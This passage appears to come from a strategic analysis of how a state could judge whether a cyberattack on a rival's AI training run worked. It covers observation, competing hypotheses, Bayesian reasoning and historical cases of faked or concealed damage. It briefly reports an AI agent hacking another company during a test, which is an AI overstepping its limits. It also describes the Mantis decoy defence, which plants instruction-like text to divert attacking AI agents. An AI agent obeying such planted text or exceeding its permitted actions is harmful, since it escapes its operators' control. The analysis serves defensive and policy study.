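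If a site draws its normal power, its chips are working, but the saboteur can't tell whether they are continuing the run, serving customers or training something else. Suppose a site uses 300 megawatts, of which the training run takes 200. The run stops, and the company fills three quarters of the idle chips with experiments it had planned to do later. Power use falls only to 250 megawatts. An observer who took this 17 percent drop as a measure of the damage would wrongly conclude that most of the run had survived.

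Satellites also may not be overhead at the right time. If a satellite with a heat-sensing camera passes once a day, and the attack could have come at any hour, the chance that a pass falls within a nine-hour stoppage is 9/24, or about 38 percent. If cloud blocks the view on half the passes, the chance of a clear view during the stoppage drops to 19 percent. For a 17-minute stoppage under a clear sky, it is about 1 percent. A month-long closure would be hard to miss, but a cyberattack that leaves the hardware intact is unlikely to cause one.

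People inside the company can explain things that a photograph can't show. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list priorities, workload, equipment and resources as the main influences on how fast a target recovers, and warn that priorities are difficult to determine. An outsider may be able to estimate how many chips a company has, but a source who was in the meeting could report whether managers decided to take some of those chips away from paying customers to rescue a training run.

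Few sources will know everything the saboteur needs. An engineer may know that the run restarted on Thursday but not whether the company changed the release date, while a finance manager may know the new date but blame a late delivery for it. After a suspected intrusion, the company may also tell fewer people what happened and watch its employees more closely, so a source may have to stay quiet for weeks.

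Intercepted messages can arrive sooner and show how worried the engineers are. But engineers who think an intruder is reading their messages have a reason to talk in person. Silence on the usual channels might then mean that the problem was trivial, or that it was serious enough for the engineers to talk elsewhere.

Purchases and hiring are better evidence of long-term effects. A company that lost thousands of chips would probably have to order more, and its suppliers would notice. If the attack only damaged files, the company might not need to buy anything. Advertisements for security engineers would suggest that the company was worried about another attack, but it might hire them even if the first attack hadn't delayed training.

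A model's release date is a poor measure of how long an attack delayed it, but developers sometimes also publish technical reports with details of the training run. Reflection's report on Beam gave the length of the main run, the share of time it spent on useful work and the number of recoveries. A saboteur might eventually learn from such a report how much time the target had lost, but the company decides what to include and would publish the report only after finishing the model.

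### The Aeroflot attack

Some targets provide a public service, and anyone can see when it stops and starts again. On 28 July 2025, a cyberattack disrupted the computer systems of Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, which cancelled more than 50 return flights that day. Two hacker groups, Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, claimed responsibility and said they had destroyed about 7,000 servers. Russian prosecutors confirmed that the airline had been hacked.

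Passengers could see the effects of the cyberattack on Aeroflot on the departure boards. By the next day, Aeroflot expected to operate 93 percent of its scheduled flights to and from Moscow, and anyone with access to flight-tracking data could check whether the planes took off. An observer could therefore measure the disruption and most of the recovery without using spies or satellites.

The damage to the servers was much harder to check. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate it, and the airline had a reason to play it down. Counting flights doesn't reveal the extent of the damage either, since an airline can keep flying with backups and paperwork while its office systems are still badly damaged. Aeroflot may have spent months rebuilding. But flights were the right thing to count for an attacker that wanted to ground the airline, and they showed that most of the disruption to travel was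 brief.

An airline has to deliver its service every day, so a saboteur can see delays and cancellations on the departure board. A training run delivers its product at the end, so the saboteur has no equivalent public sign of disruption until then.

A saboteur could watch an AI company's public services, such as its chatbot. If the chatbot became slower or the company tightened the limits on its use soon after an attack, the company might have moved chips to the damaged run, or it might have gained many new customers. A chatbot that works perfectly is no evidence that training is going well, because the company may run the two on separate machines.

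### Short stoppages and lasting harm

The easiest damage to observe is usually the easiest to repair. When an attack crashes a training run, thousands of chips may stop at once, power use may fall, and engineers start messaging each other. A well-prepared saboteur has a reasonable chance of seeing at least one of these signs. But if the checkpoints and hardware are undamaged, the run may resume within hours.

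Hidden corruption can do far more damage, but it produces none of these signs. Human sources and intercepted messages can't reveal it either, because nobody at the company knows about it.

The first outward sign may come when the company discovers the fault and stops the run. The company can start to repair the damage from then on, but an analyst who sees the run stop might think the damage has just begun.

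The length of the visible stoppage is also misleading. In the earlier example, the developer lost 25 days, 20 to corrupted work and five to diagnosis. If it kept the chips idle during the diagnosis, an outside observer would see five days of low power use, then normal use, and would probably estimate a five-day loss. The observer couldn't detect the other 20 days from power readings because a chip uses about as much electricity to repeat old work as to do new work.

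To correct the estimate, the saboteur would need to know which checkpoint the engineers resumed training from. They might learn this from a source inside the company or an intercepted message. Photographs and purchase records almost certainly wouldn't help, because an engineer can discard three weeks of training by loading an older file, without replacing any equipment. In 2010, by contrast, analysts of the Stuxnet attack had inspectors' counts of the centrifuges that Iran had removed.

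A saboteur that wants clear evidence might therefore prefer an attack that causes an obvious crash, even though the delay would probably be short. One that cares more about the length of the delay may have to wait a long time to find out whether it caused any.

### The dispute over observing rivals

Writers on MAIM have mostly argued about observation before an attack, when a state must decide whether a rival is getting dangerously close to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks MAIM's proposers have underestimated how difficult this is.

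His first objection is that the proposal would have states focus on measuring computing power, chips and data centres, when better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much and satellite images don't show them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with considerably less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

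Arnold also expects progress to come in rapid spurts, perhaps too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying on all of them could cause a crisis, because a state that can see enough of a rival's research to judge its progress can also steal that research. The United States might order sabotage after seeing China stockpile advanced chips that were really for a national cloud computing service, or it might miss an important new design and fail to act in time.

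Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they reply that any race to build superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce the danger because it encourages states to talk about their limits and to accept verification, such as inspections of data centres. They also think states would have time to react, since in most projections the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence takes months to years.

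Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They make this point about protection from physical attack, but the same size and heat also make data centres hard to hide from satellites.

Data centres are so large that a state is likely to find its rival's main sites, but their size does much less to answer Arnold's point about algorithms, which is even more of a problem after an attack. Suppose a saboteur correctly works out that its target has to repeat 60 days of training, and can count every chip the target owns. If the target's researchers have meanwhile found a method that needs half the computation, the repeat will take 30 days, half the saboteur's estimate.

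Every superintelligence race has an observation problem. That may be a fair defence of MAIM against other policies, but it doesn't much help a government that has just carried out an attack and has to find out what the attack did.

Unlike the observer Arnold has in mind, the saboteur knows where and when the attack happened, so it can focus its satellites and sources on one site during one week. It is far easier to find out whether a particular run stopped on a given day than to judge how close a country is to superintelligence. The saboteur loses this advantage once the run restarts or moves, because it then has to search the rival's whole programme again.

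China and the United States would probably not be equally able to observe the damage. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese firms work closely with a state that can watch its citizens far more freely. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. A Chinese saboteur might therefore begin with better sources than an American one, but a successful attack would give the American company a strong reason to tighten its security.

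The verification measures that Hendrycks and Khoja favour could give a saboteur evidence closer to the inspectors' counts from Natanz. But the target would have to keep cooperating with the inspectors after the attack, which Iran did not do in 2025.

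## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

Training runs are hard to predict even without interference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe this unpredictability as "providing cover to many cyberattacks". They imagine hackers quietly degrading a run so that the finished model performs poorly, which its developer might blame on bad luck or a poor design.

The saboteur also has difficulty telling sabotage from ordinary failure. If the model disappoints, the attack may be the reason, but many models disappoint without being attacked. The developer can investigate more easily because it has the logs and can repeat part of the run on other machines to compare the results. The saboteur knows that an attack took place and when, but not whether it made a difference. The more closely a covert attack resembles an ordinary failure, the less the saboteur can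 learn by watching from outside.

Equifinality means that different causes can produce the same observation. For example, a saboteur that sees its rival release a model two months late has to ask whether the attack or something else caused the delay.

### Why models are late anyway

| Explanation | What an outsider might see | What would help to rule out sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults | Repeated stops and orders for new parts | The faults began before the attack |
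| Failed design | A weak model, or none | Smaller models with the same design were also weak |
| Change of plan | Staff and chips move to another project | Managers made the decision before the attack |
| Deliberate hold | Training starts late, or a finished model stays private | The company had already argued for slowing down |

Design failures are common enough that a saboteur should expect them. Developers choose a design using small trial models, and the full-sized model may not improve as much as the trials suggested. In late 2024, several leading companies were reportedly struggling to get the gains they wanted from larger training runs, though researchers disagreed about how serious this was.

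Developers have also long held models back deliberately. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Delaney would require a whole campaign of sabotage to cause a delay that long.

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It was also overhauling its research and training systems because one of its own AI agents had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company that had just found a foreign intruder might take the same steps.

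On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a similar delay, postponing the main training run of its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. If a foreign agency had attacked the company in October, it might not believe him, since a company hiding an attack could say the same. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down. An explanation that predates the supposed attack deserves more weight than one offered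 afterwards.

### Competing hypotheses

In *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations* (2026), Chojnacki and Harrell of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argued that U.S. and NATO doctrine doesn't address equifinality, which means that different causes can produce the same result. They study operations that may break nothing, such as cyberattacks and propaganda. In one example, taken from the doctrine itself, a commander wants a city's people to support their elected government, so analysts count anti-government rallies. If there are fewer rallies, people may have begun to support the government, but the police may also have frightened them off the streets, or the opposition may have switched to less visible tactics.

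Chojnacki and Harrell identify three gaps in the doctrine. It has no formal procedure for choosing between explanations that fit the same indicators, so analysts can easily settle on the one they hoped for. It suggests weighting some indicators more heavily but doesn't explain how to set the weights or combine very different kinds of evidence. It also lacks a common way to express confidence, so commanders can't easily compare a cyberattack with a bombing raid.

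Analysts can use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed for the CIA. They write down up to seven explanations, then list the evidence and their own assumptions. They make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether the two are consistent. They remove evidence that fits every explanation because it can't help them choose. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Before reporting, they check whether their answer depends on any single item. They also decide what future events would change their minds.

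Saboteurs benefit from checking their evidence against other explanations. An analyst who sets out to show that an attack worked could point to a late release, new security staff and a drop in power use without noticing that all three also fit a deliberate pause in training.

Chojnacki and Harrell try the method on two wars. When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, hackers overloaded and defaced Georgian websites, and the government had trouble communicating with its own officials and with the outside world. The paper compares three explanations: the cyberattacks, weak infrastructure and disorganised government. All six of its indicators are consistent with the cyberattacks, while four count against weak infrastructure and two against disorganisation, so the cyberattacks are the best-supported explanation. But the comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, the invasion by Russian armoured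 forces, which could have delayed the government's press statements on its own.

The other case is the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Chojnacki and Harrell ask why Armenian soldiers and civilians fled the disputed territory so quickly. They conclude that Azerbaijan's propaganda and psychological operations explain it better than battlefield losses or Armenian disorganisation. Every indicator again fits the preferred explanation, but some are poor choices. The steady release of drone footage, for example, was part of the propaganda campaign, not an effect of it. Armenia's public admission of its losses fits all three explanations, so the analysts should have removed it under the method's rules.

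The paper also marks the collapse of Armenia's defensive lines as inconsistent with battlefield losses. It is hard to see why, since Azerbaijan had destroyed a large share of Armenia's tanks, vehicles and air defences. Correcting this entry would move battlefield losses from last place to a tie for second with disorganisation, with three marks against each. Propaganda would still rank first, with none. Under this method, an explanation with no marks against it can't be outranked, so the result depends on whether the analysts looked for evidence that might contradict it.

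Chojnacki and Harrell acknowledge that they already knew how both operations had turned out. This makes it easy to pick indicators that fit. For a fair test, analysts would have to fill in the table during an operation and later compare their answer with the enemy's records.

### North Korea's missiles

In early 2014, President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic strikes against North Korea's missile programme, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times as *America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*. The strikes were meant to ruin test launches in their opening seconds. Many missiles then exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea. North Korea tested the Musudan, a missile that could reach the U.S. base on Guam, eight times in 2016, and seven of the tests failed. Supporters of the American programme believed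 it had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to threaten U.S. cities with nuclear missiles.

The case that North Korea's missiles had been sabotaged rested on how many failed and when. Another New York Times article, reprinted in the Star-Advertiser as *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, said that 5 to 10 percent of development flights normally fail. Failures also tend to become rarer as a programme matures, but North Korea's had become more common.

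At a failure rate of 10 percent, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches is less than one in a million. This shows that the Musudan's failure rate was higher than 10 percent, but not that sabotage was the cause. If ordinary problems alone gave the missile a failure rate of 80 percent, at least seven of eight launches would fail about half the time.

The ordinary failure rate was probably high. According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, North Korea had issued the Musudan to its troops in the early 2000s without testing it. In 38 North's *Newly Revealed Missiles and a Failed Test* (2017), the transcript of a press briefing, the aerospace engineer John Schilling said that new North Korean missiles "always explode the first time". He said this had been true since the early 1990s, and he doubted that the tests back then involved any computers to attack. He also blamed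 the rushed pace of the Musudan tests, which he compared to the monthly launches of the early American and Soviet programmes. Investigating a failed launch can take months, according to the Lowy Institute, so North Korea's engineers may have launched the next missile before they knew why the last one had failed. A single flaw could then have caused several of the failures.

The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2017), in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?*, reported that 51 of the 66 missiles North Korea had launched since the start of 2014 had succeeded. The failures were concentrated in new designs, and he thought the older Scud and Nodong missiles had worked well. The Washington Times (2017) counted three Nodong failures in 2016, so the older missiles may have been less reliable than he suggested.

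Lewis's figures are strong evidence that the United States could not stop North Korean launches in general. They are weaker evidence about the Musudan, because failures would cluster among the new missiles whether the cause was sabotage or ordinary faults. A saboteur would have concentrated on the new missiles because they posed the greater threat.

The way the missiles failed might have been more informative. Several exploded on the launch pad or within seconds of taking off. Schilling thought a cyberattack was least likely to show its effects at this point, and that it would be a poor choice for the attacker because the North Koreans could see what had happened and correct it. But the New York Times had described a programme that targeted launches in exactly those seconds. Outsiders can't tell whether an early explosion is evidence for or against sabotage unless they know what the attack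 was designed to do. The attack's operators have an advantage because they already know this.

Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, doubted that hackers could have reached the missiles at all. They thought the Musudan probably used a mechanical guidance system from the 1960s, which would have no software to infect. But this argument applies only to the guidance system. The Washington Times raised the possibility that someone had tampered with parts North Korea bought abroad, and a bad part can make an engine fail. When a different missile crashed in the North Korean city of Tokchon in April 2017, Hinchliffe (2018), in *How North Korea May Have Accidentally Crashed A Missile In Its Own City*, gave engine failure as the cause, which leaves open why the engine failed.

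Observers didn't always agree on which type of missile had failed. U.S. Strategic Command presumed two missiles that exploded in October 2016 were Musudans. Lewis doubted this because the burn marks at the launch site were much bigger than after earlier tests, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea’s failed missile tests could have involved KN-08*. This probably explains why he counted five Musudan failures and the New York Times counted seven.

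The New York Times reported that even inside U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, it was nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused a particular failure. If officials had attacked only some launches, they could have compared them with the rest, but eight launches are too few for this to help much. If they had attacked four of the eight and the attacks had no effect, there would still have been a 50 percent chance that the one successful launch was among the four they left alone, which would have made the attacks look perfectly effective.

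In January 2018, former senior Obama officials said it was still unclear whether sabotage had contributed to the Musudan missile's failures. According to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*, Kim Jong Un had stopped the Musudan tests in October 2016 and moved to a better engine, apparently from a parallel programme. North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, much earlier than American intelligence agencies had expected. If sabotage did ruin the Musudan, it may only have pushed Kim towards a better missile.

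Ordinary development trouble better explains most of the failures. An untested design and a rushed schedule could have caused the Musudan's failures without any attack, and Schilling saw nothing that pointed specifically to a cyberattack. The United States may still have caused a few of them. Officials also had reasons to believe or encourage the more flattering explanation that sabotage had worked. As the New York Times observed, they could use a success, real or imagined, to argue for more spending on cyberweapons.

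### A Bayesian example

Marking evidence as consistent or inconsistent is crude, because a late release can fit two explanations and still be much more likely under one of them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, accounts for this. The analyst starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

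Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance (odds of 1 to 1) that an attack did lasting damage to a training run. The target's next model then comes out late. The analyst estimates that the probability of a delay was 0.8 if the attack did lasting damage and 0.4 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 1, and the probability of lasting damage rises from 50 to 67 percent.

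An on-time release would have been more informative. Its probability is 0.2 if the attack worked and 0.6 if it didn't, so the odds of a successful attack would have fallen to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often models are late without an attack. If more companies begin to hold back their models for safety reasons, the probability of a late release without an attack might rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and a late release would then raise the analyst's estimate only to 57 percent. The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. With the original figures, an analyst who initially gave the attack a 20 percent chance of having worked would reach only 33 percent after a late release.

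The chance that the attack caused the delay is lower than these percentages, which are the chances that it worked. Suppose 50 of 100 such attacks work. Of the 50 damaged runs, 40 produce a late model, as do 20 of the 50 undamaged runs, for a total of 60. If ordinary delays are equally common in both groups, 20 of the 40 late models from damaged runs would have been late anyway. The attack therefore caused the delay in only 20 of the 60 cases, or one in three, assuming that damage never causes a company to release a model sooner.

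U.S. doctrine requires at least 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, to call damage CONFIRMED. An analyst who starts from even odds therefore needs evidence at least 19 times likelier if the attack worked than if it didn't. Four independent indicators, each doubling the odds as a late release does, would give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 percent confidence. A fifth would raise confidence to 97 percent.

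A stop within minutes of an attack can be much better evidence that the attack succeeded than a late release. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. If ordinary stops come at random, the chance of at least one in the ten minutes after an attack is about 5 percent. If a successful attack always stops the run within those ten minutes, a stop is about 19 times as likely when the attack succeeds as when it fails. An analyst who thought success was 50 percent likely should then raise that estimate to about 95 percent after seeing a stop.

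The same evidence is much weaker for a larger run. At one failure every 18 minutes, Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips, an ordinary failure would stop the run in those ten minutes about 43 percent of the time. Seeing the run stop would therefore raise the probability only to 70 percent. In both cases, the figure is the probability that the attack stopped the run, not that it delayed the model.

### Indicators with a common cause

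Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the indicators are independent under each explanation. Suppose the analyst sees a late release, a transfer of engineers to security work and stricter rules on access to the company's computers. Each is twice as likely if the attack worked as if it didn't. If they were independent, the odds that it worked would rise from even to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

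But a single decision by the company's managers to slow down and improve security could produce the delay, the transfer and the new rules. If the transfer and the new rules always accompany a delay of this kind, whatever its cause, they provide no evidence beyond the delay itself, and the probability stays at 67 percent. In Anthropic's announcement, for example, the later start, the staff transfers and the work on security were all parts of one plan.

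Related indicators may still add a little evidence. To measure how much, the analyst should estimate how likely the transfer was, given that the model was already late. If that probability is 0.9 when the attack worked and 0.8 when it didn't, the transfer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. If the stricter rules have the same ratio, the odds that the attack worked rise to about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 72 percent, compared with the 89 percent the analyst would get by treating the three signs as independent.

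Intelligence reports can have a common source too. The articles about the sabotage in The Irish Times and the Star-Advertiser both came from the New York Times, so they were not independent confirmations. An analyst can similarly mistake an intercepted message, a human source and a foreign agency's report for three confirmations when all three repeat one rumour from inside the company. An engineer's message describing the particular fault the saboteur introduced would be far more valuable, because a safety pause or an ordinary delay would be very unlikely to produce such a message.

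## Concealed recovery and faked damage

An engineer's message describing the exact fault a saboteur introduced is good evidence of damage only if the engineer didn't expect the saboteur to read it. If a company has found the fault and suspects that someone is reading its messages, it can write the same message whether or not the fault did any harm.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts that an enemy may make damage look smaller or larger than it is. Concealing a recovery and faking damage both make the target seem further behind than it is, which gives the saboteur less reason to attack again.

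Concealing a recovery is easier than faking damage. The saboteur has already seen the run stop, so the target only has to hide the restart. To fake damage, the target has to know that somebody attacked it and roughly what the attack was supposed to do. If it guesses wrong, it may show a symptom that the saboteur knows the attack couldn't have caused.

### When deception pays

Suppose a second attack would set a developer back 40 days of training. The developer thinks one is 50 percent likely if the first seems to have failed, but only 10 percent likely if the project looks ruined. Looking ruined therefore saves it 0.4 × 40 = 16 days on average. The deception is worthwhile if the developer only has to keep quiet about a restart, but not if it has to leave its main data centre idle for three weeks to be convincing, because it would then lose 21 days to save 16.

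This calculation leaves out money, which matters more to a company than to a government laboratory. Investors may not fund a developer that seems to have lost its best model, and its customers and engineers may leave for a competitor. American law is another obstacle. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay on national security grounds, so a company with the government's help might conceal a real attack for a while. Inventing harm would be much harder to reconcile with the laws against misleading investors.

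A company may therefore prefer to hide all signs of harm. That would calm its investors, but it could also prompt the saboteur to try again. The saboteur might instead decide its methods don't work and give up, particularly if it has already used its only method.

A state worried about further attacks has more reason to look weak. Delaney suggests that if the United States thought China very likely to attack, and expected to back down, its best policy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. He also notes that the United States could present a retreat under threat as caution about safety. An announced safety pause might therefore hide either a retreat or a training run that had never stopped.

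### The explosion at the de Havilland factory

In January 1943, Britain faked sabotage on its own soil. Eddie Chapman, a British safe-breaker, had been in prison on Jersey when Germany occupied the island, and he offered to spy for the Germans. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, trained him for a year and told him to attack the de Havilland aircraft factory in Hertfordshire, which made the Mosquito bomber. According to *Eddie Chapman*, a history of the case by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, he parachuted into Cambridgeshire on 16 December 1942 and promptly turned himself in. MI5 was expecting him because British codebreakers had been reading the Abwehr's messages.

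MI5 sent Chapman to the factory with a minder to plan the attack, so that he could describe it convincingly later. On the night of 29 January, a team made the factory look from the air as if a very large bomb had exploded in its power plant. They built fake damaged transformers from wood and papier-mâché, painted tarpaulins and iron sheets to resemble half-demolished walls and roofs, and scattered rubble around the building. MI5 also planted a story in the Daily Express about an explosion at a factory on the outskirts of London. Chapman then radioed his handlers that he had succeeded.

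The deception fooled even the factory's own staff. The Abwehr was delighted, and after Chapman returned in March it gave him the Iron Cross.

The Abwehr relied mainly on the report of Chapman, the man it had sent to do the damage. It could have compared his report with the newspaper or with aerial photographs, but MI5 controlled what both would show, so agreement between them wouldn't have confirmed the damage. An aerial view survives in MI5's file on Chapman, and the National Archives' *Aerial photo of the de Havilland aircraft factory showing faked sabotage* outlines the false damage in red. It shows what a German pilot would have seen, but MI5's history doesn't mention any German flight to inspect the site, so the Abwehr may have believed the story without testing the most elaborate part of it.

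The Abwehr also had reasons to want the story to be true. Its spies in Britain were sending back very poor intelligence, and Chapman seemed to be a rare success. It didn't know that MI5 had caught almost all of its spies there and turned several into double agents.

An AI developer would find it difficult to copy this operation. MI5 knew the target, the method and the approximate date in advance, because the saboteur was working for it. A developer would usually learn of an attack afterwards and have to work out what the saboteur expected to see. It would also have to deceive the engineers who can check whether the run is working, or trust all of them with the secret.

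### Craters on the Stanley runway

The Argentine garrison in the Falkland Islands had less control over what its enemy saw. Early on 1 May 1982, a British Vulcan bomber dropped 21 bombs in a line across the airfield at Stanley, and one hit the centre of the runway. Argentine crews filled the crater within 24 hours. They also made fake craters, apparently by arranging mud and earth on the runway, to confuse British aerial reconnaissance.

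False craters are a good way to mislead someone who has only photographs. Photographs were Britain's main evidence of the bomb damage, but it also had other information. Military Wiki says, without a citation, that many sources claim the craters confounded the damage assessment, but adds that the British knew perfectly well that C-130 transport aircraft were still landing.

The Argentines had tried to hide these flights. From 2 May, their supply aircraft flew low, in radio silence and without lights, according to Think Defence (2024), a military blog. They were concealing recovery by hiding the flights and faking damage with the false craters. The deception was hard to sustain because a runway is only useful if aircraft land on it, and somebody may see them.

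The false craters did not stop the attacks either. A Vulcan bombed the airfield again on 4 May, and Harriers attacked it repeatedly later that month. In late May, the British suspected that Argentina had installed equipment there to help fast jets land, so they were still worried about how Argentina could use the runway. The false craters may have prevented a few attacks, but there is no sign that they persuaded the British to leave the airfield alone.

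The real damage was between what the craters and the flights suggested. *Corporate Lessons?*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal on air power in the war, says that transport aircraft could carry only fairly light loads, because a heavy one would have broken through the filled crater. An analyst who counted landings but not cargo would have underestimated the damage. The article adds that the bombers' orders were to "impede" Argentine operations, and that the British chiefs of staff had never expected to close the runway.

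False evidence can also make people doubt real evidence. The officer who repaired the runway after the surrender found a large crater from a Vulcan bomb, and his men needed about two weeks to mend it and the surrounding damage. Yet Her Majesty's Top Gun (2022), a website that disputes the Royal Air Force's account of the raid, questions whether the Vulcan hit the runway at all. It cites Commodore Michael Clapp, who commanded the amphibious ships in 1982 and thinks the craters in the photographs are suspiciously straight and evenly spaced.

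Argentina had more success with its main radar. Think Defence reports that the crew moved it from near the airport into the town on 13 April, hid it among houses, and left a dummy in its place. On 31 May, a Vulcan fired two missiles that home in on radar signals, and the operators switched the radar off while the missiles were in the air. One landed about ten yards away and did minor damage, and the crew soon had the radar working again. An aircrew can't easily tell whether a radar has stopped transmitting because a missile destroyed it or because someone turned it off, and a saboteur has the same difficulty with a server that stops replying.

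### Misreported flying bombs

In June 1944, Germany began to launch V-1s, pilotless flying bombs, at London. The crews needed to know where the bombs landed so that they could correct the range. By then German aircraft could rarely photograph London, so the Germans asked their agents in Britain for the time and place of each explosion. These agents were working for MI5. One of them was Chapman, whom the Abwehr sent back that month.

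The bombs were aimed at central London but tended to fall short, in the south-east of the city. Accurate reports would have helped the Germans correct their aim, but a single photograph might have exposed invented ones. The physicist R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence, described the solution in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). The agents would report places in the north and west where bombs really had fallen, but give the times of bombs that had fallen short. A photograph would show real damage at each address. The Germans knew when they had launched each bomb, so they would match the reports to the bombs that had fallen short and conclude that those had flown too far.

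For example, if a group of bombs landed four kilometres short of the target and the agents reported that it had landed three kilometres past it, crews who trusted the reports would shorten the range by three kilometres. The next group would land seven kilometres short.

The Germans could partly check the agents' reports, because they had fitted radio transmitters to some of the bombs. According to R. V. Jones, the signals correctly indicated that the bombs were falling short, but the Germans preferred to believe the agents. The bombs kept falling short on average. It is harder to say how much the deception contributed, because nobody knows how well the Germans would have corrected their aim without it.

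Chapman's handlers believed in an explosion that never happened, whereas almost every detail in the V-1 reports was true. A developer could use the V-1 method. Large runs stop so often that it would have plenty of real breakdowns to choose from, and it could let a fault report from one of them leak with the date changed to the night of the attack. The logs, the broken parts and the engineers' complaints would all be genuine, and the saboteur could discover the lie only by finding out when the fault had really occurred.

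### Decoys in computer networks

Some scholars think computer networks favour this kind of deception. In *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that people mistake the ease of deception online for ease of attack. An intruder has to deceive its victim to get in and stay hidden, so it has to hold back against complicated targets, where one mistake could expose the whole operation. The defender can also deceive the intruder, by hiding what is valuable and planting fake systems and files that waste the intruder's time or reveal its presence.

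This argument about break-ins is plausible, and it applies at least as well to damage assessment. An intruder who wants to know whether an attack worked has to rely on what they can see on the network, which the defender controls. However, the defender can only plant evidence where it expects the intruder to look.

The Tularosa study tested decoys on more than 130 professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. Each participant tried to penetrate a test network. Some faced a network with decoy machines and some didn't, and in each case the researchers told some participants that there might be deception and told the others nothing. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). They found that behaviour changed most when decoys were present and participants had been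 warned of possible deception, compared with the group that had neither decoys nor a warning.

People who are warned about decoys can try to avoid them, but they also have to wonder whether each real machine is a decoy, which may be why the warning didn't help. If saboteurs react the same way, a company could benefit from letting it be known that it plants false evidence, because saboteurs would then trust its real evidence less. The study supports this only indirectly, because its participants were trying to break in and none had to decide whether a machine that had stopped working was really broken. They also had far less time than an intelligence agency, which can wait months for a second source.

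Attackers increasingly use AI models, and researchers have tried to deceive those as well. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence that offers an attacking model deliberately vulnerable decoy services. When the model connects, it receives text that it may mistake for instructions, which can divert it from the attack. Mantis was over 95 percent effective in the paper's experiments. The models tested are now two years old, and current ones may be much harder to fool. A saboteur still has reason to be careful about letting an AI agent judge its own attack, because a false reply could mislead the agent about the damage as easily as about how to get in.

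### What a target could fake about a training run

How far the saboteur should trust a sign of damage depends largely on what it would cost the target to fake it. The cost often differs between pretending to be hurt and pretending to be well:

| Sign | Cost of looking more badly hurt | Cost of looking less hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Low, apart from the legal risk and worried investors | Low, with a similar legal risk |
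| Staff messages | Low if only a few people take part | Low, since engineers can talk in person |
| Power use | High, because working chips have to stand idle | Low if the chips still work, since they can do other jobs |
| Orders for new chips | Moderate, since a growing company can use the chips anyway | Low until spare parts run out |
| Model releases | High for a company that depends on sales | High, because it needs a good model to release |

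Keeping power use at idle levels is expensive because the developer loses the use of its chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that it could rent out for $2 an hour each. If it leaves them idle for 30 days, it gives up $144 million worth of computing. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and $60 per megawatt-hour, it saves only about $6 million on electricity. It also loses a month of training, which may matter more than the money.

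Few companies would pay to leave a site idle for a month just to fake damage, so a site that draws almost no power for that long has probably stopped working, whatever the cause. Normal power use is much weaker evidence that the training run is unharmed, because the company may have switched the chips to other work.

A developer could make the damage look worse than it is by shutting down one site and continuing the run at another. It would need spare chips at the second site, and a saboteur that knew about that site could watch its power use rise. A developer that had already planned to close a building for repairs could create the same impression at lower cost by moving the repairs to the week after the attack.

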